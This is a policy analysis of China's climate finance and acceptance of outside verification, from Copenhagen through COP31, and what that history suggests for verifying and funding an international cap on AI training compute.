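At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a ten-year loan of $100 million at 2 per cent interest, with the principal due at the end, has a grant equivalent of about $23 million. The same loan at 5 per cent interest has a grant equivalent of zero. The OECD method counts both loans as $100 million, the same as an outright grant of that size.

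This makes developed countries look more generous too, since much of their climate finance consists of loans. But export credits, which help foreign customers buy a country's goods, make up more than a quarter of China's total and about 3 per cent of the developed countries'. Lending by Chinese state-owned commercial banks is also hard to classify as public or private. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, includes it because many Annex II states report similar loans from profit-making public agencies.

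The World Resources Institute thinks its estimate is too low. The estimate leaves out Chinese overseas funds and lending programmes worth $140 billion, because their managers don't disclose how much goes to climate projects.

Chinese finance also goes to different projects. Nearly 93 per cent of it is for cutting emissions, mostly through large infrastructure such as the light railway in Addis Ababa. Very little pays for flood defences or water supply, which the poorest countries need most.

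### Two disputes in Antalya

COP31 in Antalya ended on 22 November 2026, nearly 48 hours late, without adopting its main text, the Antalya Pact. Governments were arguing about fossil fuels and about money, with different groups of countries opposing each other in each dispute.

The pact failed because of the dispute over fossil fuels. The last draft referred to the 2023 agreement on moving away from fossil fuels but didn't name coal, oil or gas. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, called the omission "unconscionable", according to allAfrica. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) lists Panama and the Marshall Islands among the other objectors. An editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) also attributes the breakdown primarily to the fossil-fuel dispute.

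The finance dispute was about who would deliver what developed countries had already promised. The previous conference had agreed to triple finance for adaptation by 2035 but had not set a baseline, so the target could be $120 billion a year if the baseline was $40 billion, or $90 billion if it was $30 billion. An earlier draft in Antalya included the $120 billion figure, but the final one did not. Developing countries also wanted a two-year work programme on Article 9.1. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports that they got a largely procedural version, despite resistance from the EU. Governments pledged about $50 million to the UN's Adaptation Fund, which is seeking at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029.

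Diplomats told Reuters that China sided with developing countries on finance and resisted specific targets for phasing out fossil fuels, according to AsiaOne's *Why China is unwilling to be the world's next climate leader* (2026). China pushed hardest on trade, seeking language against the tariffs that keep its electric cars and solar panels out of Western markets. Global Times reported that after the collapse, China's chief delegate, Li Gao, said he was deeply disappointed and warned against mutual recriminations.

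China's new offers were modest. Xinhua's *Chinese VP urges Global South solidarity to achieve green development* (2026) lists lighting for 50,000 African households over five years, clean stoves in 100 villages, and training for officials. At five people per household, the lighting would reach 250,000 of the roughly 600 million Africans who lack electricity. Vice-President Han Zheng described this help as coming from a fellow "member of the Global South", and in the same speech urged developing countries to press developed ones to keep their commitments.

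### Whether China should fill the American gap

The United States was the largest contributor to climate-related development finance in 2024, according to *The greening of development* (2026). Once it leaves the UNFCCC in February 2027, it will no longer be bound by the treaty's finance duty, and the remaining Annex II states will face the $300 billion goal without it. Many governments hoped China would do more. In March China had promised in its five-year plan to "actively participate in and lead global climate governance", as Mother Jones' *John Kerry* (2026) notes. Vanuatu's climate minister told Reuters he would like to see China take a larger role.

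Beijing has decided not to bid to host the 2028 conference, two people told Reuters. Hosting would have brought pressure for stricter targets. A larger role could also have led to demands for more money and reopened the question of whether China should still count as a developing country. A person familiar with the government's thinking said it saw no need to host, since China already leads in renewable technology.

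Global Times rejects the idea that developed countries can wait for China to "pick up the tab". This is legally correct, because an American default doesn't transfer the obligation to China, which never had one. The newspaper's evidence of China's generosity is weaker. It claims that China "provided" developing countries with $132 billion in clean technology and investment last year, nearly as much as all developed countries' climate finance. The figure comes from a Reuters analysis published in Business Standard, *How China's clean-tech machine is transforming the global climate fight*, which warns that the two totals are not directly comparable. About $92 billion of it was exports, which the buyers paid for, and the other $40 billion was investment by Chinese companies.

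The exports still do a lot of good. An analysis cited by Reuters estimates that they will prevent 257 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, about as much as France emits. Cheap equipment may do more to cut Pakistan's emissions than another loan would, but it doesn't help a village that needs a sea wall.

A stronger case for a Chinese duty to pay rests on capability, but accepting that duty could be expensive. The World Resources Institute cites an estimate by the Center for Global Development that China's fair share of international climate finance is between 3.4 and 6 per cent. China's actual share was already near the top of that range if loans are counted at face value. The same percentages of $300 billion would be $10 billion to $18 billion a year, two to four times what China provided on average in the past decade. An assessed contribution also grows with the total and with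 the payer's economy. China's share of the UN's regular budget, which member states divide largely by income, rose from about 3 per cent in 2010 to 20 per cent in 2025.

Voluntary giving avoids this and lets Beijing choose the recipients and the year, favour projects that use Chinese equipment, and stop without breaching a treaty. Ma Jun, who directs a Chinese environmental group, told Global Times that such giving "should not be conflated" with developed countries' obligations.

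### Giving away AI while claiming lighter duties

China could take the same position in an AI agreement, asking for looser limits as a developing country while supplying models, training and computing power to poorer ones. It has begun to combine climate aid with AI aid through MAZU, its weather-warning system that uses AI. Xinhua counts more than 200 cloud-based MAZU products in over 50 countries. *Çin Cumhurbaşkanı Yardımcısı Han, BM Erken Uyarı girişimine destek çağrısı yaptı* (2026), a Xinhua report in Turkish, adds that President Xi promised in July to bring the system to 30 countries within five years.

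Under the climate treaties, a country can be a donor and still legally count as a developing country. In an AI agreement, any AI systems it gave to other countries would also be evidence of its own capability. A government that provides such systems can still argue that it has fewer chips than the United States, but it can hardly argue that it is unable to comply with a limit on its largest training runs.

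Donated compute would also need rules that donated solar panels don't. Suppose China built a data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips in a country exempt from the cap on national stocks. If the chips counted towards the host's total, China could expand abroad while staying within its own limit. Running at half their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could also complete a $10^{24}$ FLOP training run in about 56 hours, or about 28 hours in the lower-precision format that Scher and colleagues assume. The treaty should count the chips towards China's total as long as a Chinese company owns or controls them, and allow inspections wherever they are.

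Dollar value would be a poor measure of such gifts. The price of an H200 server in China tripled in the year to October 2026, so a donor could have counted the same machines for three times as much toward a target set in dollars. Hours of computing time delivered to users would be harder to inflate.

### What China might fund

A compute agreement would need money to pay for inspectors and a secretariat, to help poorer states register their data centres, and perhaps to give those states access to models and chips.

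Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first split the regular budget, and their shares would depend on the measure used to divide it. The table assumes a budget of $500 million a year, roughly that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

| Basis for dividing the cost | China's share | China's payment |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute delivered since 2022 | 12% | $61 million |
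| GDP at market exchange rates | 40% | $200 million |
| UN budget shares | 48% | $238 million |
| Equal halves | 50% | $250 million |

Even the largest of these payments would buy only about 8,000 H100s at 2025 prices, so China could easily afford it. China would be more likely to object to the precedent than to the amount, because paying as one of two leading AI powers would undercut its claim to lighter limits. Payment in proportion to compute would suit China best, because it would owe little at first and the formula would put on record that the United States holds far more chips.

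The agreement could fund access for poorer countries largely through voluntary contributions, which would let China and the United States compete to be generous. Inspection, however, needs assessed contributions. If payments to an inspection fund fell as far short as those to the Adaptation Fund have, large clusters would go unchecked while the ban on large training runs was supposedly in force.

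## How far China accepted outside checks, from Copenhagen to the Paris rulebook

At Copenhagen in 2009, China and the United States argued about who could check China's emission cuts as well as how large they should be. China has since agreed to report regularly and to accept written questions from foreign experts. It has not accepted on-site inspections of the climate measures it funds itself.

### What each side wanted at Copenhagen

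Negotiators discuss outside checks under the heading of MRV, or measurement, reporting and verification. The Bali Action Plan of 2007, which set the agenda for Copenhagen, asked developing countries for climate action "supported and enabled" by finance and technology, "in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner". The wording did not make clear whether outsiders could verify all of a developing country's climate actions or only those that other countries had paid for. China held to the narrower reading. It already accepted checks on foreign-funded work, since auditors inspected its CFC factories while the Multilateral Fund was paying to close them.

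The United States wanted outside checks on the actions China paid for itself. In Dialogue Earth's *Sino-American Entanglement/Misunderstanding over MRV*, David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, explains that Congress had long demanded a firm number and international oversight from China. China had just announced its intensity target, so the dispute turned to oversight. On 17 December Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, made American support for $100 billion a year in climate finance conditional on that oversight. Lin and Buhi recount that she called the lack of any commitment to transparency "a kind of deal breaker".

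The American demand was milder than it sounded. Doniger said nobody would inspect factories, and John Kerry, then a senator, described the aim as an exchange of information. Neither side had clearly defined the oversight in dispute.

He Yafei, China's vice foreign minister, replied that afternoon that China could consider "international information swaps, dialogue and cooperation" as long as nobody interfered with its sovereignty, according to Dialogue Earth's *Is there a “middle way” in Sino-American “transparency”?*. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, estimated that the two sides were about 75 per cent in agreement. Developing countries were willing to give a UN body reports on their domestic checks. Developed countries also wanted to discuss the reports, and China feared that they would use the discussions to raise awkward subjects, including human rights.

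The Copenhagen Accord kept the distinction Beijing wanted between self-funded and foreign-supported actions, but gave Washington international discussion of the self-funded ones. Developing countries would verify their self-funded actions at home and report the results every two years, with "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. Actions with foreign support would face international verification. *Testimony Of Mr. Rob Bradley* counted the reporting system among the two most important things China agreed to at Copenhagen. That was a fair judgment, because China had by then sent the UN only one emissions inventory, for 1994.

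### How the rules tightened

The UN conference in Cancún a year later turned the accord's compromise into formal decisions. Developing countries would file "biennial update reports". Experts would analyse each report, and other governments could then ask questions about it. The experts could point out missing information, but they had to work "without engaging in a discussion on the appropriateness of the actions" (UNFCCC 2018, the analysis of China's first report). The experts who analysed that report finalised their summary in consultation with China.

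Article 13 of the Paris Agreement put all countries under one system for reporting and review, which was to operate in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner". Governments wrote the detailed rules at Katowice in 2018. ICAT (2022), a report on how far China's practice fell short of the new requirements, lists stricter inventory methods, more frequent inventories, more detailed reports and changes to expert review.

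| | After Cancún | After Katowice |
|---|---|---|
| Report due | Every two years | Every two years |
| Latest inventory year | Up to four years before filing | Up to two years before filing, or three with flexibility |
| Work of the experts | Technical analysis and a summary | Review against common rules, with recommendations |
| Visit to the country | None | For the first report, unless a developing country claims flexibility |

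The Katowice rules preserve CBDR through "flexibility". A developing country decides for itself whether it lacks the capacity to meet a particular requirement. It has to name the requirement, explain the difficulty and estimate when its capacity will improve. Reviewers are not allowed to question whether it lacks the capacity.

The review covers the emissions inventory, progress towards the national pledge, and any support the country gives to others, according to Transparency Partnership (2026). Experts can ask where a number came from, why a category is missing or how the country calculated its progress. They can't judge whether the pledge is ambitious enough or the domestic policies adequate. They must also pay particular attention to developing countries' capabilities and circumstances. The UNFCCC secretariat's 12-page guide, *How to operationalize paragraph 147 of the Modalities, Procedures,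 and Guidelines*, covers this rule.

A country that files a bad report receives recommendations for its next one. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can open a case on its own if a country files no report. If a report repeatedly and seriously departs from the rules, the committee needs the country's consent to consider the problem. Even then, it can only give advice, help the country find support, or recommend a plan for improvement.

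### What China has reported

China's reports have become much more current. The table draws on *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review*, a presentation by Gao, Ma and other officials and researchers who worked on the reports. The table leaves out two longer national reports from 2019 and 2023 and an update report that China filed with its first transparency report.

| Report | Filed | Latest inventory year | Age of the data |
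|---|---|---|---|
| First national communication | 2004 | 1994 | 10 years |
| Second national communication | 2012 | 2005 | 7 years |
| First update report | 2017 | 2012 | 5 years |
| Second update report | 2019 | 2014 | 5 years |
| Third update report | 2023 | 2018 | 5 years |
| First transparency report | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years |

China took longer to start reporting on time. Its first update report was due in December 2014, but it filed the report on 12 January 2017, according to UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the first biennial update report of China*. By the end of 2022, China had filed two of the five update reports due. It met the end-of-2024 deadline for its first transparency report, according to Xinhua's *China submits documents on tackling climate change to UN* (2025). That report put China's 2021 greenhouse gas emissions at 13 billion tonnes including land use, 4.3 per cent more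 than in 2020, according to Dialogue Earth's *China’s carbon peak yet to come*.

China used at least four flexibilities. Its newest inventory was three years old. It reported emissions for only 2005, 2020 and 2021, while the full rule requires every year since 1990. It gave no emissions projections. It also chose a centralised review, in which the experts meet in one place instead of travelling to China.

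The review took place from 15 to 19 September 2025. The seven experts came from Brazil, Cuba, El Salvador, Japan, Norway, Russia and Turkey, and China received more than 80 written questions. Gao and colleagues gave their account while the experts were still preparing their report. They describe requests for missing information, for explanations of methods and for links to sources. They mention no dispute over the emissions total, but they speak for the government under review. They concluded that China should explain gaps in future "instead of simply 'skipping' them".

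In June 2026 the Chinese government presented the report to other parties, which had already sent questions. UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026) collects the answers. Japan, South Korea and the European Union all asked about the old or missing inventory years. China replied that it is a vast country whose basic statistics arrive at different speeds and need several rounds of checking. New Zealand asked about projections. China said its second report would not contain them either and that it was seeking financial and technical support to develop them.

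Some of this is plausible, since figures on farming and forests do take longer to compile than figures on coal. But more than 300 experts and 32 government departments worked on the report, and China has since held a workshop with the UN secretariat on building capacity for such reporting, according to UN Climate Change (2026). In a different kind of review, someone could have asked which of the missing years China was really unable to supply.

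One of Canada's questions did produce new information. Asked how it had changed its definition of carbon intensity, China listed the sources it had added, mostly fossil fuels used as raw materials for products such as ammonia, methanol and ferroalloys. The list doesn't include the carbon dioxide that limestone gives off in cement-making. Myllyvirta and Schäpe had attributed part of the upward revision of China's five-year result to falling cement output. If the five-year plan uses the definition China gave Canada, cement explains none of the revision, which is then more puzzling than they thought.

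### The coal revision

The official reports rely on China's energy statistics, which have needed large corrections. In his 2010 testimony, Bradley argued that the national figures were already good enough to track the intensity target, because statisticians in Beijing could compare sources. They would notice, for example, if a power company reported burning more coal than a mine reported producing.

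Two years later, Guan and colleagues reported in *Nature Climate Change* that China's provincial energy figures for 2010 implied 1.4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than its national figures did. A nationwide economic census then led the statistics bureau to raise its estimates of coal use back to 2000. The 2012 estimate rose by 17 per cent, from 3.53 billion to 4.12 billion tonnes. Burning that much extra coal emits roughly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than Germany emitted that year. The increases were larger for recent years than for earlier ones, so China's progress on carbon intensity looked slower than it had under the old figures.

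No treaty body had asked for the correction. Outsiders could see that two sets of published figures disagreed, but only China's own census could show which was closer to the truth. Beijing published the result shortly before the Paris conference, when it was embarrassing, which suggests that the earlier undercount was due to poor measurement rather than an attempt to mislead other governments. Independent research also produced lower estimates. In 2015 Liu and colleagues analysed coal from Chinese mines, found that it contained less carbon than the international default values, and put China's 2013 emissions 14 per cent below other leading estimates.

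### CFC-11 and the stations in Korea and Japan

Since 2006, countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. In *Nature* in 2018, Montzka and colleagues showed from measurements at remote stations that the gas's atmospheric concentration had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then only half as fast. They estimated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

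In 2019, Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, where readings jumped when the wind came from particular parts of the mainland. They combined these readings with wind models and found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The stations were too far away to detect emissions from most of the rest of China.

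In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11, and the Chinese government sent inspectors to foam and chemical plants. Annual CFC-11 emissions from eastern China then fell by about 10,000 tonnes, to 5,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below their level before the rise. Worldwide emissions fell by 26 per cent between 2018 and 2019.

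The stations did not need Beijing's permission, and China could hardly dismiss measurements that several research groups had confirmed. But Chinese inspectors still had to find the factories, and the first published evidence of the rise came about five years after it began.

China does not regularly check its greenhouse gas reports against air measurements. When Canada asked about this in 2026, China said its inventory team had tried comparing its figures with published estimates based on air measurements, and found that those estimates fluctuated more from year to year than its own data. That objection is reasonable for carbon dioxide, which forests, soils and oceans also absorb and release, but it would be weak for CFC-11, which has no natural source.

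### What outsiders can see of AI compute

Atmospheric measurements can't identify a training run, because the power station supplying it would emit the same carbon dioxide if the electricity went to a steel mill. Analysts have some basis for estimating how much compute went into a published model, but a developer that had broken a cap could keep the model secret. Outsiders would then have to rely on evidence from buildings, power use and chip sales.

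Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a data centre must be to escape notice. Cooling equipment is the most useful sign. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. In the one study they rely on, a program that classified satellite images detected all the data centres above 10 megawatts and none below. The last two columns of the table assume that each chip runs at half its peak low-precision speed, as Scher and colleagues do.

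| H100s at a hidden site | What could give it away | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Power use and cooling on a scale that is hard to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unless someone hides them | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Very little, since the site fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |

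The level of the cap therefore determines how much access inspectors need. To break a cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP within a few months, a country would have to hide a site with around 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding one would be difficult, though they can't rule it out. Satellites couldn't detect violations of a $10^{24}$ FLOP cap, because a country could break it with a few racks in an ordinary warehouse. Better algorithms, and methods for training one model across several small sites, will make even the higher cap harder to check.

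Chip sales offer a second check, much like comparing the coal that mines sell with the coal that power stations burn. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even a modest error would matter. If China's count of 1.12 million chips were too low by 17 per cent, as its coal figure for 2012 was, about 190,000 chips would be missing. At a single site, they could perform $10^{27}$ FLOP in two months.

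### What requires access or new hardware

Finding a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing. Power readings show that a site is busy, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Programs that also use data on network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested such programs against an operator who disguises the work.

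The paper rates 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. One is a meter inside the chip that counts the chip's operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but engineers designed them for debugging and software can access them, so they would offer little protection against a government determined to cheat. A tamper-resistant meter would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, a treaty could rely on such meters starting sometime between 2032 and 2034.

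Beijing might not want them even then, because a sealed component that reports on the chip's work, or can stop it, would look a lot like the hidden vulnerabilities it already fears in American chips. Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese meter. The two governments would have to design and test any such meter together.

Until then, verification would depend on cameras, instruments that measure power and network traffic from outside the chip, and inspectors with regular access to the chips. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training job to check that the results match. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work at declared sites, partly because inspectors who remained unsure could have the chips switched off. They don't examine how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement, which is the harder political problem.

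### Which concessions would carry over

China's habit of filing reports in a common format and its willingness to answer foreign experts in writing would both be useful in a compute treaty. Compute would be easier to report than emissions. A greenhouse gas inventory has to cover everything from power stations to manure, whereas the world probably has no more than a few thousand data centres above 10 megawatts, so China could not credibly claim to lack the statistics to list its own.

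The climate treaties' reporting schedule would be too slow to be useful for a compute treaty. When other governments discussed China's report in June 2026, the latest emissions figures in it were four and a half years old. Training compute that grows fourfold a year would increase about 500-fold in that time. A compute treaty would need declarations before a large training run begins and updates every few weeks while it continues.

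Self-declared flexibility would be worse still, because a government could announce that its records did not yet cover a certain cluster, and inspectors would have no right to ask whether that was true. Poorer countries might reasonably get help registering their data centres, but no country with enough chips to break the cap could be allowed to excuse itself from reporting them.

The distinction China defended at Copenhagen may be more helpful for a compute cap than it looks. Beijing accepts that foreigners may check what they have paid for. If Washington licensed advanced chips in return for a cap, inspections of the data centres that received them would fit that principle fairly well. The principle would not cover Chinese-made chips.

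Inspecting those chips would require more than China has ever conceded on climate, though it has conceded as much on chemical weapons. China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors visit its chemical plants under rules that apply equally to the United States. Equal treatment may address Beijing's worry about sovereignty better than lighter duties would. The United States would also have to open its companies' data centres to an inspectorate that China helped to run, and American AI companies would probably resist that as strongly as Beijing resisted outside verification in 2009.

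## Which Chinese industries gained from climate pledges, and who would gain from an AI cap

China refused even a voluntary emissions target at Kyoto, announced one in 2009, and in 2014 promised that its emissions would peak. Most explanations for the change involve events inside China, and they can be tested by comparing the dates of those events with the dates of the pledges.

### What changed before each pledge

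Air pollution is the most popular explanation for China's climate pledges, but the Beijing smog that turned coal burning into a political problem came in January 2013, more than three years after the first target. The South China Morning Post dates China's first signal that it would accept a legally binding agreement to the Durban talks of 2011. Smog may help explain the 2014 pledge to peak emissions. John Kerry later said that the Obama administration saw in 2013 that China had its own interest in a deal and "tried to tap into that", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, U.S. relationship key in climate agreement* (2015). However, a government that only wanted cleaner air could have fitted its power stations with filters, which remove soot and sulphur but not carbon dioxide.

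China has depended on imported oil since 1993, but it refused an emissions target at Kyoto in 1997. Worry about imports can also favour coal, which China mines at home. *China's climate policy reaches critical juncture* (2020) warned that tension with the United States was pushing Beijing towards coal. CREA's *Built for backup, contracted to run* finds that China's coal production and imports together fell by 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, despite the closure of the Strait of Hormuz that year.

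The slowdown in heavy industry fits the 2014 pledge better than the 2009 target. Hilton and Kerr's article *The Paris Agreement* attributes China's new position mainly to the "New Normal", a plan for slower growth with more services and less heavy industry, which shaped policy from 2011. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) drew a similar contrast with 2009, when China spent 4 trillion yuan to keep its economy growing. Coal use fell in 2014, the year of the peaking pledge, and promising a peak is much easier when fuel use has already slowed. The 2009 target came in the middle of the stimulus, so the slowdown can't explain it. But that target was easy to accept for another reason, since the five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 already required a 20 per cent cut in energy use per unit of output.

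Diplomatic standing seems to best explain when China made its climate pledges, though economic plans largely determined their content. China announced its main targets just before the Copenhagen climate summit, beside President Obama in Beijing, and at UN meetings in 2020 and 2025. Legal Planet's *China and the Paris Agreement* (2015) adds that Chinese leaders wanted to appear in Paris as a "responsible major developing country". According to Zhang (2016), in *Are China's climate commitments in a post-Paris agreement sufficiently ambitious?*, China reportedly opposed any mention of a 1.5°C limit in Paris and then gave way to the most vulnerable countries. Standing also explains this concession, which no Chinese industry needed.

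### The growth of the clean industries

| | 2009 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity installed in China that year | 0.2 GW | 15 GW | 315 GW |
| Wind capacity installed in China that year | 14 GW | 31 GW | 119 GW |
| Electric vehicles made | almost none | 0.34 million | 16.6 million |
| Exports | over 95% of solar panels | about half of solar panels | 3.4 million electric vehicles |
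| Renewable energy jobs | about 0.9 million (2006) | 3.5 million | 7.3 million (2024) |

In the last column, the job figures come from OGN's *Renewable energy jobs record minimal growth* and the rest come from Carbon Brief's *Clean energy drove more than a third of China's GDP growth* (2026). The earlier figures are rounded industry and agency estimates, and their job counts leave out large dams.

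In 2009 Chinese solar companies sold nearly everything abroad, so German and Spanish subsidies mattered more to them than any Chinese target. These companies can't have been a major force behind the first pledge. By 2015 capacity in some clean sectors was growing by 30 to 60 per cent a year, as the Center for American Progress (2015) noted, but from a small base. Government support built these industries before they were large enough to have much influence on the government.

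Carbon Brief puts China's clean-energy sectors at 15.4 trillion yuan ($2.1 trillion) in 2025, or 11.4 per cent of GDP, up from 7.3 per cent in 2022. It calculates that without them the economy would have grown by 3.5 per cent instead of 5.0. That probably overstates their effect, because some of the money and workers would have gone to other industries, and because the total includes railways, which make up 12 per cent of it. Exports came to $95 billion for solar components and $101 billion for batteries, but both figures use 2022–23 prices. At actual prices, solar exporters earned 8 per cent less than in 2024, despite shipping more.

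Renewable energy employment in China has stopped rising. IRENA's *Highest Annual Growth of Renewables Jobs in 2023, Reaching 16.2 Million* (2024) counted 7.4 million jobs there in 2023, and the total was slightly lower in 2024. Wind jobs rose from 745,000 to 1.16 million between those two years, according to Power Peak Digest. Unless the counting method changed, the other renewable industries must have lost about half a million jobs.

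### How coal and steel shaped the pledges

Shanxi, Inner Mongolia, Shaanxi and Xinjiang mine about four-fifths of China's coal, and their budgets depend on it. Fossil fuels, mostly coal, still supplied 58 per cent of the country's electricity in 2025. China also makes more than half of the world's steel. State-owned companies dominate coal and power. *Mapping China's Climate & Energy Policies* (Hart, Zhu and Ying, 2018) lists state industry among the outside groups that influence climate policy, through its economic power.

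The pledges gave these industries time. In 2014 China pledged that its emissions would peak around 2030, and its intensity targets allowed emissions to rise with output. Steel has since joined the national carbon market, which has so far given companies free allowances in proportion to their output, so a steel mill that expands receives more allowances. adelphi's *China in international climate politics* concluded that the conflict between growth and climate policy had not fundamentally changed despite China's new diplomacy.

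Coal companies kept proposing new plants after government approvals fell. The government approved more than 100 GW a year in 2022 and 2023 (S&P Global, *China approves 25 GW of new coal power projects in H1 2025*, 2025), but only 10.3 GW in the first half of 2024 (ABC News, *China is backing off coal power plant approvals after a 2022-23 surge*). In 2025 companies proposed a record 161 GW, although many existing plants were running at half their capacity (Patel, *'Rush' for new coal in China hits record high in 2025*, 2026). They sought approval for another 51 GW in the first quarter of 2026, while the central government was trying to slow construction (Energy Connects, *Chinese Firms Speed Up Plans to Build New Coal Power Plants*, 2026).

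Energy security is a rival explanation. Changemakr's *China's coal power rebounds as record clean energy goes to waste* attributes the surge in coal plant approvals to the power shortages of 2021. The blackouts gave officials a reason to build power stations even without industry lobbying. But high coal prices were the main cause of those shortages, and building more plants doesn't make coal cheaper.

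Security also can't explain why coal plants get guaranteed sales. CREA reports that coal generators are expected to sign annual contracts covering 60 to 70 per cent of the electricity they delivered the year before. A backup plant doesn't need to run most of the time. It needs to be paid for being available, and China introduced separate payments for that in 2023. China wasted an estimated 360 terawatt-hours (TWh) of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026, enough to cover all growth in demand and let coal generation fall.

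### Who makes climate policy

China's delegation at Copenhagen included Xie Zhenhua of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, and He Yafei, a vice foreign minister. The NDRC ran climate policy and also approved major energy projects, so the officials who made climate promises worked in the same agency as those who could make them harder to keep. The foreign ministry cared more about sovereignty and unity with other developing countries, which helps explain why CBDR remained central even as China's targets changed.

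In 2018 the government moved the climate department to the new Ministry of Ecology and Environment. The ministry would draw up climate strategy and jointly lead international negotiations, according to Caixin Global's *Regulatory Shakeup Gives Boost to Climate Change Reform* (2018). Its predecessor had preferred a carbon tax, according to Climate Cooperation China's *China announces Government reshuffle, vows to stick to ETS* (2018), but China carried on with the carbon market. Li Gao headed the climate department when it moved. Global Times reported that in 2026, as a vice minister, he set out China's aims for the Antalya conference. The transfer put climate officials in a ministry more sympathetic to their work, but they had little control over coal because the NDRC kept energy policy.

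### How quotas rewarded refrigerant makers

Refrigerants are a clearer test of whether companies gain from a limit, because the Kigali Amendment led directly to production quotas. The government based each company's HFC quota on its production from 2020 to 2022. Large producers therefore received large quotas, and newcomers could not undercut them by building a factory.

Prices rose once the quotas took effect in 2024. HFC-32, the main refrigerant in Chinese home air conditioners, sold for more than 50,000 yuan a tonne in June 2025, 42 per cent more than a year earlier, according to GMT8 Press' *Refrigerant prices rise again* (2025). By December it sold for 63,000 yuan a tonne, about 50,400 yuan more than its raw materials cost, based on SunSirs figures. The 2025 production quota was 280,300 tonnes, according to Futu. If producers had sold the full quota at December's margin, they would have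 earned about 14 billion yuan ($2 billion) above the cost of raw materials.

Net profit at Zhejiang Juhua, one of the largest producers, rose by 147 per cent in the first half of 2025 while revenue rose by 10 per cent, and the company expected the quota system to keep helping it (Quartr's *Zhejiang Juhua (600160) H1 2025 earnings summary*). The market for older HCFC refrigerants is similarly concentrated, and four companies hold 82 per cent of the production quota. Appliance makers pay the higher prices, and the quota increase for 2026 gave them only 1,171 more tonnes of HFC-32, or 0.4 per cent.

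### When Beijing accepts a limit

Both cases suggest that Beijing accepts limits when a domestic industry profits from them, as HFC producers did from their quotas, or when the limits match its existing plans, as the 2009 intensity target and the 2014 peaking pledge did.

The claim about profits is weaker because the refrigerant makers' gains came years after China agreed to the Kigali Amendment. Those gains also don't show that the companies asked for the amendment. In the earlier case of CFCs, the ministry in charge of the chemical industry opposed joining the Montreal Protocol, and China joined once foreign aid was available. Compensation can therefore lead China to join a treaty, as profit can.

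The clean industries also get less from Beijing than their size would suggest. By late 2025 Chinese factories could make about 1,200 GW of solar panels a year, while the world installed around 650 GW. A strict national target would have helped sell the surplus, but Beijing set a modest one for 2035 and introduced a pricing system that makes new solar and wind farms compete with coal on unfavourable terms.

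The claim about existing plans has a different weakness, which is that almost any voluntary pledge will match some plan. The claim is useful only if the plan was public before the negotiations began. It is easier to test the narrower claim that Beijing resists any limit that would stop an industry it is still building, unless someone pays it to accept the limit.

### Who would gain from a compute cap

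Companies' interests are a weaker guide to Chinese policy on AI than on coal. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes AI in China as a state-led project whose companies act less independently than American ones. Private AI developers also lack the provincial governments and state-owned parent companies that support the coal industry. Their losses under a cap would influence policy mainly if officials thought the country was losing too.

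**Chipmakers** would lose from a cap on the national stock of chips, which would directly limit their sales. Production quotas based on past output of AI chips would mostly benefit Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Chinese refrigerant makers, by contrast, gained from quotas because they already dominated world production. A cap on single training runs would do Huawei and Cambricon less harm, because companies would still need chips to run models, and Beijing already steers that work towards Chinese processors. The biggest threat to them is a deal in which Washington offers American chips in exchange for the cap.

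**Cloud companies** such as Alibaba and Tencent could gain from a cap on the national stock of chips if they kept the ones they already owned. Chips would become scarcer, so the owners could charge more to rent them out, much as the refrigerant makers raised their prices. Start-ups would pay the higher rents. A cap on training runs would instead save the large companies some of the money they spend competing at the frontier, but most of them also develop models and might prefer to keep competing.

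**Open-weight developers**, which publish their models for anyone to download, could operate under the loosest of the published caps but not the strictest, which DeepSeek had already exceeded in 2024. Any cap would also slow the development of the American models that Chinese developers have learned from. Inspectors can't control further training of a model that anyone can download, so a strict treaty might also restrict the publication of models.

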